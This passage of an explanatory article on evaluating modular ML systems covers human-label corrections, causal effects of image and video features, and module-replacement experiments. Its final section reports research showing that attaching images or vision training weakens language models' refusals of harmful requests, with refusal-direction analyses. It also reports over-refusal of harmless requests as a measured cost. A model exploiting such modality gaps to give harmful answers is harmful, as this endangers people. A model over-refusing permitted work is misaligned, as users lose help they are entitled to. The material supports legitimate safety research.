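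Researchers could also easily cheat by trying many combinations of model and prompt and reporting only the one that gives the result they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of those where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

### Correcting predictions with a hand-labelled sample

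A small set of human labels can correct the estimate as well as help to choose a model. *Prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning* are two methods that do this. In the simplest case, the researcher averages the model's predictions over all the data, has people label a random sample, and adds the average difference between the human labels and the predictions in that sample:

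corrected average = (average of f(X) over all items) + (average of Y − f(X) over the labelled items).

If the model overstates grooming by two points, the second term will be about minus two points, whatever caused the error. To estimate an effect, the researcher corrects each group's estimate separately, then subtracts one from the other. In the invented example below, a model has processed 10,000 frames for each of two particle types, and people have labelled 400 random frames from each type.

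| | Particle A | Particle B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the predictions | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Correction from the labelled frames | −2 points | +4 points | −6 points |
| Corrected average | 28% | 24% | 4 points |

The correction reduces bias but increases uncertainty, because it is estimated from only 400 hand-labelled frames per group. Suppose the model gives yes/no answers, misclassifies 10% of frames, and the frames are independent of one another. The uncorrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, which makes the wrong answer of 10 look very certain. The corrected estimate is 4 points with a margin of about 4.5, so the interval includes zero. With the 800 hand-labelled frames alone, the margin would be about 6 points. Adding the predictions narrows the margin about as much as labelling 80% more frames by hand would, though a less accurate model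 would narrow it less.

The method requires correct human labels and a model that was not trained on the labelled frames, since training on them would make it seem more accurate than it is. Every frame must also have a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. Labelling only the frames the model is least certain about breaks this condition, because errors on the other frames would go unmeasured. If some frames have a higher chance of selection than others, the researcher divides each frame's difference by its chance of selection so that the more heavily sampled frames do not count too much. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so 400 frames from two videos contain much less information than 400 frames from forty videos.

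Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to about the intended rate, but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The simplest alternative was to discard the language model's labels. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the hypotheses without a difference produced a false positive. Mixing human and language-model labels without a correction produced false positives in 30% to 40% of them, because the many language-model labels outweighed the few human ones. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was still about 20%.

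The best method thus depends on which mistake is worse. A road authority that would spend millions because of a false effect might prefer a small hand-labelled sample, or a corrected estimate with a wide margin of error. If it only wants a list of effects to investigate, it might accept more false positives to miss fewer real effects.

All these corrections need human labels from the experiment itself. In *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) address the harder case in which a new experiment has no labels. They train a model on a similar experiment with labels for the same outcome, though it may have used a different treatment. They show that, with unlimited data, the estimate is valid if the model has *conditional calibration*, meaning that its predictions are right on average within each treatment group and each set of relevant conditions. Both brackets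 in the formula for treatment effect bias are then zero, even if the model misclassifies individual frames.

A model may be well calibrated in one experiment and poorly calibrated in the next, for instance because it relies on the background. *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* therefore proposes a constraint on the model's internal representation that allows calibration to carry over, and a training method, Deconfounded Empirical Risk Minimization, to enforce it. Researchers still cannot check directly whether the predictions are calibrated in the new experiment without labels from it, but a few hundred labels would at least let them look for large errors.

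### When the image contains the cause

In the ant experiment, the vision model measured the outcome, and the researchers knew the treatment because they had applied it. Other studies estimate the effect of something in the image itself. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, asked whether the skin tone of a person in an Instagram post affects the number of likes. Such photographs also differ in lighting, styling and setting, which may affect likes, so a simple comparison of likes by skin tone would mix these effects with that of skin tone.

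A common solution is *double machine learning*. One model predicts the likes from the other features of the image, and another predicts the treatment, here whether the skin tone is dark or light. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the true value, which leaves Ỹ for the likes and T̃ for the treatment, and estimates the effect as

τ = Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃².

This uses only the variation in skin tone that the other features do not explain. Researchers often represent those features with the vector from a standard vision encoder, but that vector describes everything visible in the image, including skin tone. Liu and colleagues call this *visual treatment leakage*. In the extreme case, skin tone can be predicted perfectly from the vector, so T̃ is close to zero for every image and the formula divides one tiny number by another. The model for likes may also attribute the effect of skin tone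 to the image vector, which leaves less of it in Ỹ.

Liu and colleagues made a second version of each photograph to remove the treatment from the vector, making the skin lighter or darker and changing little else. They trained a new encoder to produce nearly the same vector for both versions, then subtracted most of the remaining difference. They tested this on real image vectors with simulated likes, so that they knew the true effect. The typical error was 0.317 standard deviations with standard vectors, to which they had added extra leakage, 0.052 with the new vectors, and 0.168 with no image features. Adjusting for the leaky vectors was therefore worse than not adjusting.

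Most of this improvement may have come from retraining the encoder rather than from removing skin tone. In a further simulation, a version of the new encoder without either removal step had an error of 0.050, against 0.043 for the full method, though this simulation may not be comparable with the earlier one.

They then applied the methods to 232,089 real posts, which had 6,192 likes on average. The last column gives R² for the model that predicts likes, measured on posts it had not trained on. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

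| Method | Estimated effect of darker skin | 95% interval | R² for likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +74 likes | not reported | not applicable |
| Standard image vectors | −1,455 likes | −2,494 to −415 | −0.003 |
| New image vectors | −522 likes | −1,070 to +26 | 0.626 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the negative R² as a sign of leakage, but it could also mean that standard vectors are poor at predicting likes. Some of the improvement to 0.626 may come from posts the new encoder had already seen, because its training included predicting likes and the paper describes holding posts back only for the later models.

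Nobody knows the true effect for the real posts. The number of followers, the platform's algorithm and the time of posting may all matter, and an image doesn't show them. The skin-tone measure uses the colours in the photograph, so dim lighting can make the same person count as darker. The study gives good reason to distrust the estimate of −1,455, but weaker reason to accept −522.

### Features that come and go in a video

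Causal estimates from video must also account for time, because a viewer's reaction may depend on what appeared ten seconds earlier, and a feature that is on screen now is likely to stay there. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how such features affect reactions recorded throughout a video.

They first pass the video through a generative model that can reproduce it, and take the vectors the model uses to rebuild each short segment. These vectors contain nearly everything visible, so they should include whatever else affects the viewer. A second network compresses them into a smaller set of numbers, which predicts the viewer's reactions when combined with the record of when the feature appeared. The analysis then adjusts for these numbers.

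The method does not ask what would happen if the feature appeared in every segment, since few real videos look like that. Instead, it changes the odds. If a feature has probability p of appearing in a segment, given when it appeared before, the new probability is

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p).

When p is 50%, a δ of 5 raises the probability to 83% and a δ of 0.5 lowers it to 33%. The estimated effect is the difference in average reactions between these two settings. If the feature always or never appears at some point, p is 1 or 0 and q equals p whatever δ is, so the method never has to estimate reactions to a sequence that does not occur.

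Nakamura and colleagues generated 10,000 levels of the game Super Mario Bros. and had a fixed program play them. The treatment was the appearance of Princess Peach at the top of the screen, and the outcome was how often Mario jumped. Peach has no influence on the program, so her true effect is zero. But Mario has to jump over pipes, and Peach appeared more often in segments with more pipes. She appeared in 21% of segments without pipes and 79% of those with three.

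Without any adjustment, Peach seemed to make Mario jump. Adjusting for the average number of pipes removed most of this false effect, but the confidence intervals still excluded zero in every segment analysed. Like the daily truck totals, a pipe count omits necessary details even when it is correct. It doesn't record where the pipes stand or when Mario reaches them. The new method's confidence intervals generally included zero.

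However, the true effect was zero in every level, so the test shows only that the method can avoid reporting an effect that doesn't exist. A method that pulled all estimates towards zero would also have passed. Levels in which Peach changed Mario's behaviour by a known amount would show whether the method can also measure a real effect.

The method also assumes that the feature can change without changing anything else in the same segment that affects the viewer. That holds for Peach, who floats above the game, but it is less certain for a politician in a campaign advertisement, because the setting and camera angle may also change when the politician appears. The feature can also leak into the vectors, since they must contain it to rebuild the video. Nakamura and colleagues suggest checking whether the vectors predict the feature almost perfectly, because that would leave too little variation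 to compare.

The study applied the method to 849 television advertisements from the 2020 US presidential campaign, which 1,108 people rated continuously while watching. When Democratic candidates were more likely to appear, the estimated ratings rose among Democratic viewers and fell among Republican ones. People had pressed a key to mark when each candidate was on screen, so the study does not show what would happen to the estimates if a detector supplied this information and missed some appearances.

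## Experiments that repair or replace one module

In the ant experiment, human labels showed how far a vision model's mistakes distorted the final estimate. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, had earlier used people to work out how much the output of a system with several imperfect modules would improve if one module were better. Building a better module just to test this is expensive, so they paid people to correct one module's output by hand, passed the corrections to the next module and ran the rest of the system as usual.

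### People in place of a better module

The test case was the image-captioning system that produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". Its visual detector supplies words with scores, its language model turns them into sentences, and its caption ranker picks one. The designers trained the three modules separately on the same collection of captioned photographs.

Nushi and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random and hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each module had its own kind of repair:

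- For the detector, workers looked at the image and the list of detected objects or activities, removed wrong words and added missing ones.
- For the language model, workers marked sentences that were badly worded or described an implausible situation, and the system dropped them. They did not see the image, because the language model has no access to it either.
- For the ranker, workers saw its ten best captions in random order and picked up to three that fitted the image. The caption with the most votes became the output.

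Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, before and after each repair. A caption counted as satisfactory if a majority gave it 4 or 5.

| Module repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Caption ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The ranker mattered more than the designers had assumed. For 80.8% of the images, at least one of its ten best captions was already satisfactory, but it often chose a sentence containing a word with a low detection score instead. The designers had expected the detector to matter more, and it looked like the weak point because only 44% of the objects it listed matched the workers' corrected lists. Without better sentences to choose from, a better ranker could select satisfactory captions for at most 80.8% of the images.

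The language-model repair removed about a quarter of the captions in the top ten. It helped little because most badly worded captions had other faults.

### Repairs that made captions worse

The designers could not find the weak module by inspecting captions such as the one about the blender, because all three modules had contributed to the mistake. Either a stricter detector or a better ranker could have prevented it.

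Nushi and colleagues propose testing for this kind of component entanglement by repairing two modules separately and then together. If neither repair helps by itself but the two together do, the modules are entangled. Over the whole set of images the effect was modest: the separate gains added up to 27.5 points, and the joint gain was 29.1. However, some repairs depend on each other while others fix the same captions, and these opposite effects can partly cancel out in the average.

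Correcting only the detected activities did not improve the captions and may have made them slightly worse. When workers made these corrections, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference of seven images in 1,000 could be chance, but all five automatic scores that compare captions with human-written ones also fell. The language model could not always form a sensible sentence from the corrected activities and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

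Another photograph shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. Kästner and colleagues reprint the detector's scores for it, which include 0.63 for "glasses" and 0.91 for "computer", although there was no computer. The caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", which is wrong but close. The repair removed "computer" from the word list and raised the scores of the correct words to 1.0. The new caption described a person "wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model gives a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them. The first caption probably left out the glasses because the detector had scored them low. Correcting the word list made the caption less accurate, which is a non-monotonic error on a single image.

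### What the crowdworker method cannot test

The method requires that people can read and correct whatever passes between the modules. They can do this with a list of words but not with the vectors that a learned connector passes to a language model. Information must also flow in one direction, without loops.

The repairs simulate a nearly perfect module, whereas a real upgrade corrects some errors and introduces others. Nushi and colleagues suggest imitating this by applying only some of the corrections, but in their experiment they applied all of them. They also left the later modules unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model would have used correct activities well after training on them.

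The ranker had a further advantage because people repaired it by choosing the captions they liked, and the final measure was how much people liked the captions. An engineer who built a better ranker would probably gain less than 15.8 points.

### A module that has adapted to another's errors

Retraining the later modules does not always fix the errors caused by replacing an earlier one. Suppose a detector misses one truck in five at every hour. The next module, trained to predict hand counts, multiplies detections by 1.25, so 100 trucks produce 80 detections and a correct estimate of 100. Engineers then install a better detector that finds 99% of trucks by day and 85% at night. With the old multiplier, 100 daytime trucks now produce 99 detections and an estimate of 124. Retraining the second module would not fully correct the estimates if it still used one multiplier for all hours, because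 it would need about 1.01 by day and 1.18 at night.

If half the trucks in the new training data crossed at night, the new detector found 92% of all the trucks, and retraining changes the multiplier to 1 ÷ 0.92 = 1.087. The estimate is then 107.6 when all 100 trucks cross by day and 92.4 when all cross at night. The old system correctly estimated 100 in both cases. If a bridge closure moves the traffic from day to night, the retrained system reports a loss of about 15 trucks, while the old one would report no loss.

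Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a *self-defeating improvement*: the new version of a module does better on its own test, but a later module does worse even after retraining. To find the cause, they divide the later module's error into parts. Let v be the earlier ("upstream") module and w the later ("downstream") one, and let L(w∘v) be the expected error when w runs on v's output. L* is the lowest error that any system could achieve, w† is the best conceivable module for v's output, and w_H is the best one of the type the designers chose. Then

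L(w∘v) − L* = [L(w†∘v) − L*] + [L(w_H∘v) − L(w†∘v)] + [L(w∘v) − L(w_H∘v)].

The first bracket is the *upstream error*, which no later module can undo. In the truck example, this error rises if the interface carries only daily totals, because a total does not show how many trucks crossed at night.

The second bracket is the *downstream approximation error*. Even if the interface carries the hour of each detection, a module with a single multiplier cannot use that information.

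The third cause is *downstream estimation error*. A module with separate multipliers for day and night could use the information, but it may have too few hand-counted nights to learn the night multiplier well. The remedies for the three causes are, in order, a richer interface, a more flexible later module and more training data.

When a module depends on two upstream modules, Wu and colleagues further split the upstream error to isolate the part due to entanglement, which they call the *upstream compatibility error*. It measures how far one upstream module is from the best possible match for the other. Suppose a system combines a camera with a microphone that picks up trucks the camera misses in fog. A new sound model with a higher average score may miss those trucks too, and the system would then fail to detect them.

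### Better depth estimates, worse car detection

Wu and colleagues looked for such an effect in a system like those self-driving cars might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph a street. The first module estimates *disparity*, the distance by which each point shifts between the two images. A fixed formula, z = C/d, where C depends on the cameras, converts disparity d into depth z. The resulting cloud of points in space goes to a car detector and a pedestrian detector.

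One experiment compared two versions of the disparity module. The old version was trained to minimise errors in depth, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The new version did better on the test chosen for this module, with an average disparity error of 1.21 against 1.28.

This could hurt performance because, under the formula, a small disparity error Δd causes a depth error of about (z²/C)Δd. The same disparity error therefore causes 16 times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10, so training on depth favours accuracy for distant points. The new module's disparity error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but higher beyond that (1.20 against about 1.11).

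The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections. Wu and colleagues retrained each detector to work with the disparity module it was given.

| Detector | Old module | New module | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
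| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Most cars were far away, where the new module was worse, so Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in car detection to upstream error. This does not explain the loss in pedestrian detection, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new module was better. However, the training data included distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had probably become noisier. Wu and colleagues corrected this fault in the downstream detectors by removing distant pedestrians from the training data, and both detectors then scored higher with the new module than with the old one. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 rather than 30.53, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 rather than 44.10.

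The losses for cars are only about one point, and the tables do not show how much scores vary between training runs, so the pedestrian result for Point-RCNN is stronger evidence. The new module was also better only on a score that treats near and distant points alike. A team that knew the system was for finding distant cars could have scored the module on depth, which would probably have favoured the old version.

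### New language models in old surroundings

Both studies are now dated. The captioner is from 2015, and a single vision-language model can now do its work. In current systems, the part engineers replace is often a language model, and a newer model with higher test scores looks like a safe substitute.

A replacement module can still get answers wrong that its predecessor got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a *negative flip* and define the negative flip rate as P(new model wrong | old model right). They examined five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These counts cover the model alone and exclude any effects of the update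 on other modules.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) replaced only the model and kept the rest of the system fixed. The task was to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. One method asks for the grade directly. In the second method, a model writes questions that a relevant passage should answer, and a grader then rates how well the passage answers them. Here they kept the questions written by the oldest model in each family and replaced the grader. The table shows the percentage of grades that exactly matched a human assessor's.

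| Replacement | Direct grade | Grade from questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 55.8 → 35.6 | 39.0 → 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | 58.1 → 42.8 | 47.9 → 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8 → 36.1 | 15.2 → 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8 → 54.1 | 52.1 → 52.7 |

The move to GPT-5 mini made one method worse and the other better, so its effect depended on the combination of model and instructions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the match rate varied by less than 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini Flash models. The Gemini upgrade raised the average, but with the direct method, the newer model misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly. The figure was 6.7% for the upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1, which also raised the average.

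*AutoLab* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for agents that carry out research and engineering tasks. It tested four newer models in an unchanged *harness*, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Three scored modestly higher than their predecessors. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.09 lower on average than Qwen 3.5 Plus, although it still scored a strong 0.88 on developing machine-learning models.

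### Adjusting the system after a replacement

Some of the damage from replacing a model comes from settings that suited the old one. In *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026) built a system in which small networks select which language models to consult and which of their answers to discard. These networks are tuned to the output scale of the models they were trained with. After replacing a model, Ghosh and Chakraborty used 64 sample questions to convert the new model's outputs to that scale and left the networks unchanged.

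Before any replacement, the system answered 78.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Without the conversion, accuracy fell to 60.1% in the first batch after a replacement and was only 71.4% in the tenth. With the conversion, accuracy started between 69.3% and 75.4% for swaps to a different model and was within half a percentage point of the original level by the tenth batch. Accuracy also recovered after the swap to a newer Qwen model, but at 78.1% it was no higher than before.

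In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the new model to the system instead. Their system has three language models that take turns adding to a shared text. After 20 rounds of joint training, the researchers replaced the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer one with 8 billion. The score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18% and then recovered slowly with further training. They avoided most of the drop by first training the new model on 500 samples of the shared text, which kept its responses close to those the other models had been trained with. This also gave better final results than retraining all three models from scratch within the same budget.

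A replacement model's performance also depends on what it inherits. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes replacing a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 4-billion-parameter one partway through tasks that span several sessions. In web shopping, the small model scored 12.9 when it did all the sessions itself, 47.5 when it took over with the large model's complete record, and 10.7 when it took over with a summary instead. The two handovers differed only in the interface between the models, and the small model's score on its own would have been a poor forecast of its score with the complete record.

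### Testing a changed module inside the system

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes in its theoretical analysis that improving one module never harms another. Under this assumption, engineers can choose the best model for each module separately, so three modules and ten candidate models require 30 tests instead of 1,000. The teddy-bear caption and the car detectors are counterexamples, but they don't show how often the assumption fails.

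*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In its simulation, a two-armed robot put a peg into a hole using separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Each module came in four versions that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Replacing the reaching module changed the system's success rate by between −59 and +55 percentage points. The average change was close to zero because gains from installing the best version cancelled losses from removing it.

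In all twelve swaps of the reaching module, the system's success rate moved in the same direction as the module's own score. When Qin and colleagues blended the weights of two versions into intermediate ones, the correlation between the two measures was 0.94. But over 48 possible updates of all four modules, choosing by the module's score gave the right decision in only 75% of cases. Testing the whole system every time did no better, partly because the rule allowed losses of up to five points, which the reference answer counted as failures. Testing the whole system only when the two versions had similar scores raised the figure to 81% with half as much testing.

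This "own score" was unusual, however, because Qin and colleagues measured how often a module completed the whole task when it controlled the robot from start to finish. A truck detector cannot estimate the effect of a bridge closure by itself, so its own score has to be something narrower, such as the share of trucks it finds. Scores of this kind misled the engineers in the earlier experiments.

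Quick checks are still useful before the full test. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes software that screens a new module for changes in its interface, permissions and behaviour. The software stopped 18 of 24 faulty test versions and accepted all 18 good ones, so a quarter of the faulty versions would have gone into use. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which covers a year of running such systems in a large company, reports that monitoring each model separately missed problems in the whole system, while replacing one model at a time inside the pipeline sped up improvement.

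Engineers should test a changed module inside the system, because the module's own score does not reliably predict how the system will perform. They can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, adjust the later modules, run them again, and count corrected and broken outputs separately. If the new version corrects 60 of 1,000 outputs and breaks 40, the net gain is 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(60 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 2 points, so the upgrade may have made no difference on average. Engineers should still check the 40 broken outputs. If most of them are night-time counts from days when the bridge was closed, the new version will bias the estimated effect of a closure even if the average gain is real.

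## Experiments on joining vision and language models

Adding a module, like replacing one, can change a part that already worked. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and test those refusals on text. Experiments since 2024 show that attaching a vision module can weaken the refusals, even when the combined model is trained only on harmless images and text.

### How developers attach an image encoder

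Developers usually add vision to a language model by using a connector to join it to an encoder already trained on images, as in the vision-language models described earlier. The language model then processes vectors for image patches together with those for words, whereas a language model that calls a vision tool only gets text back.

Training usually has two stages. LLaVA's developers first trained only the connector on captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) recount in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that early designers often kept the language model frozen throughout to preserve its language skills, but that such models did less well with images.

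The language model has normally learned from text alone to refuse harmful requests before it is joined to the vision model. The second training stage may overwrite what it learned. Training on text also does not determine how the model responds when part of a harmful request is an image, because the vector for an image patch need not resemble the vector of any word. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), most combined models get little further safety training with images, because harmful examples with images are harder to collect.

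### Refusals before and after vision training

Lee and colleagues tested the first possibility. They took LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with safety training, and gave it LLaVA's vision training, after removing every training example that a text classifier or an image detector flagged as unsafe. They then sent the model harmful requests as text without images and used a classifier to judge the answers.

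Before vision training, the model gave harmful answers to 6.5% of the requests in one test set, SorryBench, and 10.9% in another, WildJailbreak. After training, the rates were 26.2% and 58.1%. The combined rate, in which WildJailbreak counts for far more, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's other language abilities stayed about the same.

The original model was also far too cautious. It refused 68% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, and vision training cut this to 19.6%. So the model became more willing to answer in general, which partly explains the rise in harmful answers. On three test sets with images, the vision-trained model gave harmful answers to 96.2% of requests, but the original model could not take images, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

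### The same request with and without an image

Other researchers test one fully trained model with and without images. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless image that was not needed to answer it. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the images and 1.9% without them. With a blank image the rate was still 56.9%, so the images' content explains little of the difference. Liu and colleagues call the result without images the performance of the "backbone", the language model inside. But they measured it on the combined model after vision training, so it cannot show what that training changed.

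*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models, including newer ones, on 972 requests from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, which has a text-only version and an image version of each request. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests.

| Model | Text only | With image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
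| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the models refused less because the image made the harmful purpose harder to recognise, since 83% to 98% of the open models' unrefused answers addressed that purpose at least in part. The exact refusal rates are less certain. LLaVA's rate of 0.6% amounts to only six refusals in 972 requests, but in a later test on 772 of those requests, the same paper reports a rate of 25.4% with images, or about 196 refusals. The two tests must have differed in how they ran the model or counted refusals.

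An image can also make a model more cautious. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to each request and left the text unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini. Clearly neutral requests were hardly affected in three of the four commercial models. On harmful requests, the blank image reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models showed no such rise in refusals of harmless requests, and two other open models refused fewer of them. The drop that Liu and colleagues found in LLaVA therefore does not occur in every model given a blank image.

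### Forgetting or a shift in representations

Forgetting must have caused much of the loss that Lee and colleagues measured, because their text requests contained no images that could disturb the model. Earlier research had linked refusals in this language model to layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues found that after vision training, the internal vectors in these layers had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the original ones, where 1 means the same direction. Higher layers had changed even more, but freezing them during vision training protected refusals less well than freezing layers 6 to 14. Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped mainly with text requests and only modestly with images.

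Forgetting cannot explain why one finished model refuses a request as text and answers it with an image, since the model's weights are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues propose that the image moves the model's internal vectors away from the region in which it learned to refuse. *MMAligner* describes a test of this. The researchers averaged the vectors of harmful text requests that the model had refused, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a "refusal direction" d. The position of an input with vector h along this direction is

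s = (h − m) · d,

where m is the average vector of harmless inputs with images. To find the value of s at which the model starts refusing, they pushed harmless inputs along d until it did.

A push of this size made the four open models refuse 68% to 92% of harmless requests with images. An equally large push at right angles to d made them refuse in at most 18% of cases. So the models could still refuse when an image was present. But harmful requests with images often fell short of the threshold. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests passed it, compared with only 43% of harmful requests with images.

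This experiment shows that a shift accompanies the missing refusals, but not what causes it, and the direction of the shift seems to vary between models. D'Incà and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from text also works for images in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5. However, the vectors of both harmless and harmful images were shifted towards refusal, especially in Gemma 3, which hid the difference between them. Subtracting the average vector of plain coloured images revealed the difference. Such a shift might explain why blank images raise refusals in some models, but *The Uncontrolled Variable* examined only answers and cannot confirm this. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that refused and answered inputs are clearly separated in the internal representations of Qwen3-VL, partly separated in those of LLaVA-1.6 and hardly separated in those of Phi-3-Vision.

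### Safe inputs, unsafe output

In all these tests the request itself is harmful. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) presents SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the sentence are harmless separately but create a risk together. Another benchmark, MSSBench, includes a mild example of the same kind. Someone asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, and the image shows the photographer standing on the track. A good answer would start with a warning, but a module that checked only the text or only the image would find nothing wrong.

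The main part of SIUO has 167 hand-made cases in nine areas, including privacy, dangerous behaviour and misread information. Human judges rated whether each answer was safe and, separately, whether it was useful, because a model could score well on safety by refusing everything. In 2024 the best of 15 models, GPT-4V, gave safe answers in 53.3% of cases, and most of the others scored below 50%. With so few cases, the margin of error for GPT-4V is about 7.6 points, so its lead over Gemini 1.5 (52.1%) and GPT-4o (50.9%) could be due to chance.

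Later results are hard to compare with these. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, pooled SIUO with a second benchmark, MOSSBench, and had 14 open models rate how risky each case was. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median model scored 0.61 with the images and 0.71 without them. Models can evidently infer much of the answer from the wording of the requests, which differs between the two benchmarks, so a good score on the pooled set does not show that a model has combined image and text.

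MSSBench had a similar flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 88.4% of its conversational cases correctly, but a rule that labels every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe scored 82.3%, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. Barrios and Barrios therefore selected 88 pairs of scenes in which image size does not indicate the correct label. Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on these, so it seems to judge what the image shows.

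A model can label a scene correctly and still give an unsafe answer. The small model LFM2.5-VL-3B gave "unsafe" a probability of 70% when asked to classify the scene on the track. But when asked the photographer's question instead, it produced an explanation of shutter speeds that did not mention the track.

### What the remedies cost

Lee and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of further safety training with images. They either mixed the safety examples into the vision training or added them afterwards. All figures in the table are percentages. MMBench is a test of ordinary questions about images.

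| Version of the model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Harmful answers, SIUO | Harmless questions refused | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vision training | 10.4 | – | – | 68.0 | – |
| After vision training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 19.6 | 65.3 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 39.5 | 21.2 | 66.1 |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 73.2 | 60.1 |

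Mixing the examples in barely reduced usefulness, but it helped little with text requests and left many harmful answers on SIUO. Adding them afterwards nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused almost three quarters of the harmless questions. That version's score on MME, another test of image questions, fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Lee and colleagues got a better balance between safety and usefulness by averaging the weights of the over-cautious model with those of one trained for conversation about images, in a ratio of 4 to 6.

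Liu and colleagues corrected the shift while the model was running, without retraining it. They estimated how an uninformative image moves the internal vectors and subtracted that movement. The share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, while its score on science questions fell only from 68.0 to 66.1. *MMAligner* later reported much less favourable results. Models using this method or one of three similar ones refused 56% to 63% of harmful requests with images, averaged over four models, and their MMBench scores fell by 21% to 32%. The measured loss of usefulness from a remedy thus depends heavily on who tests it and which test they use.

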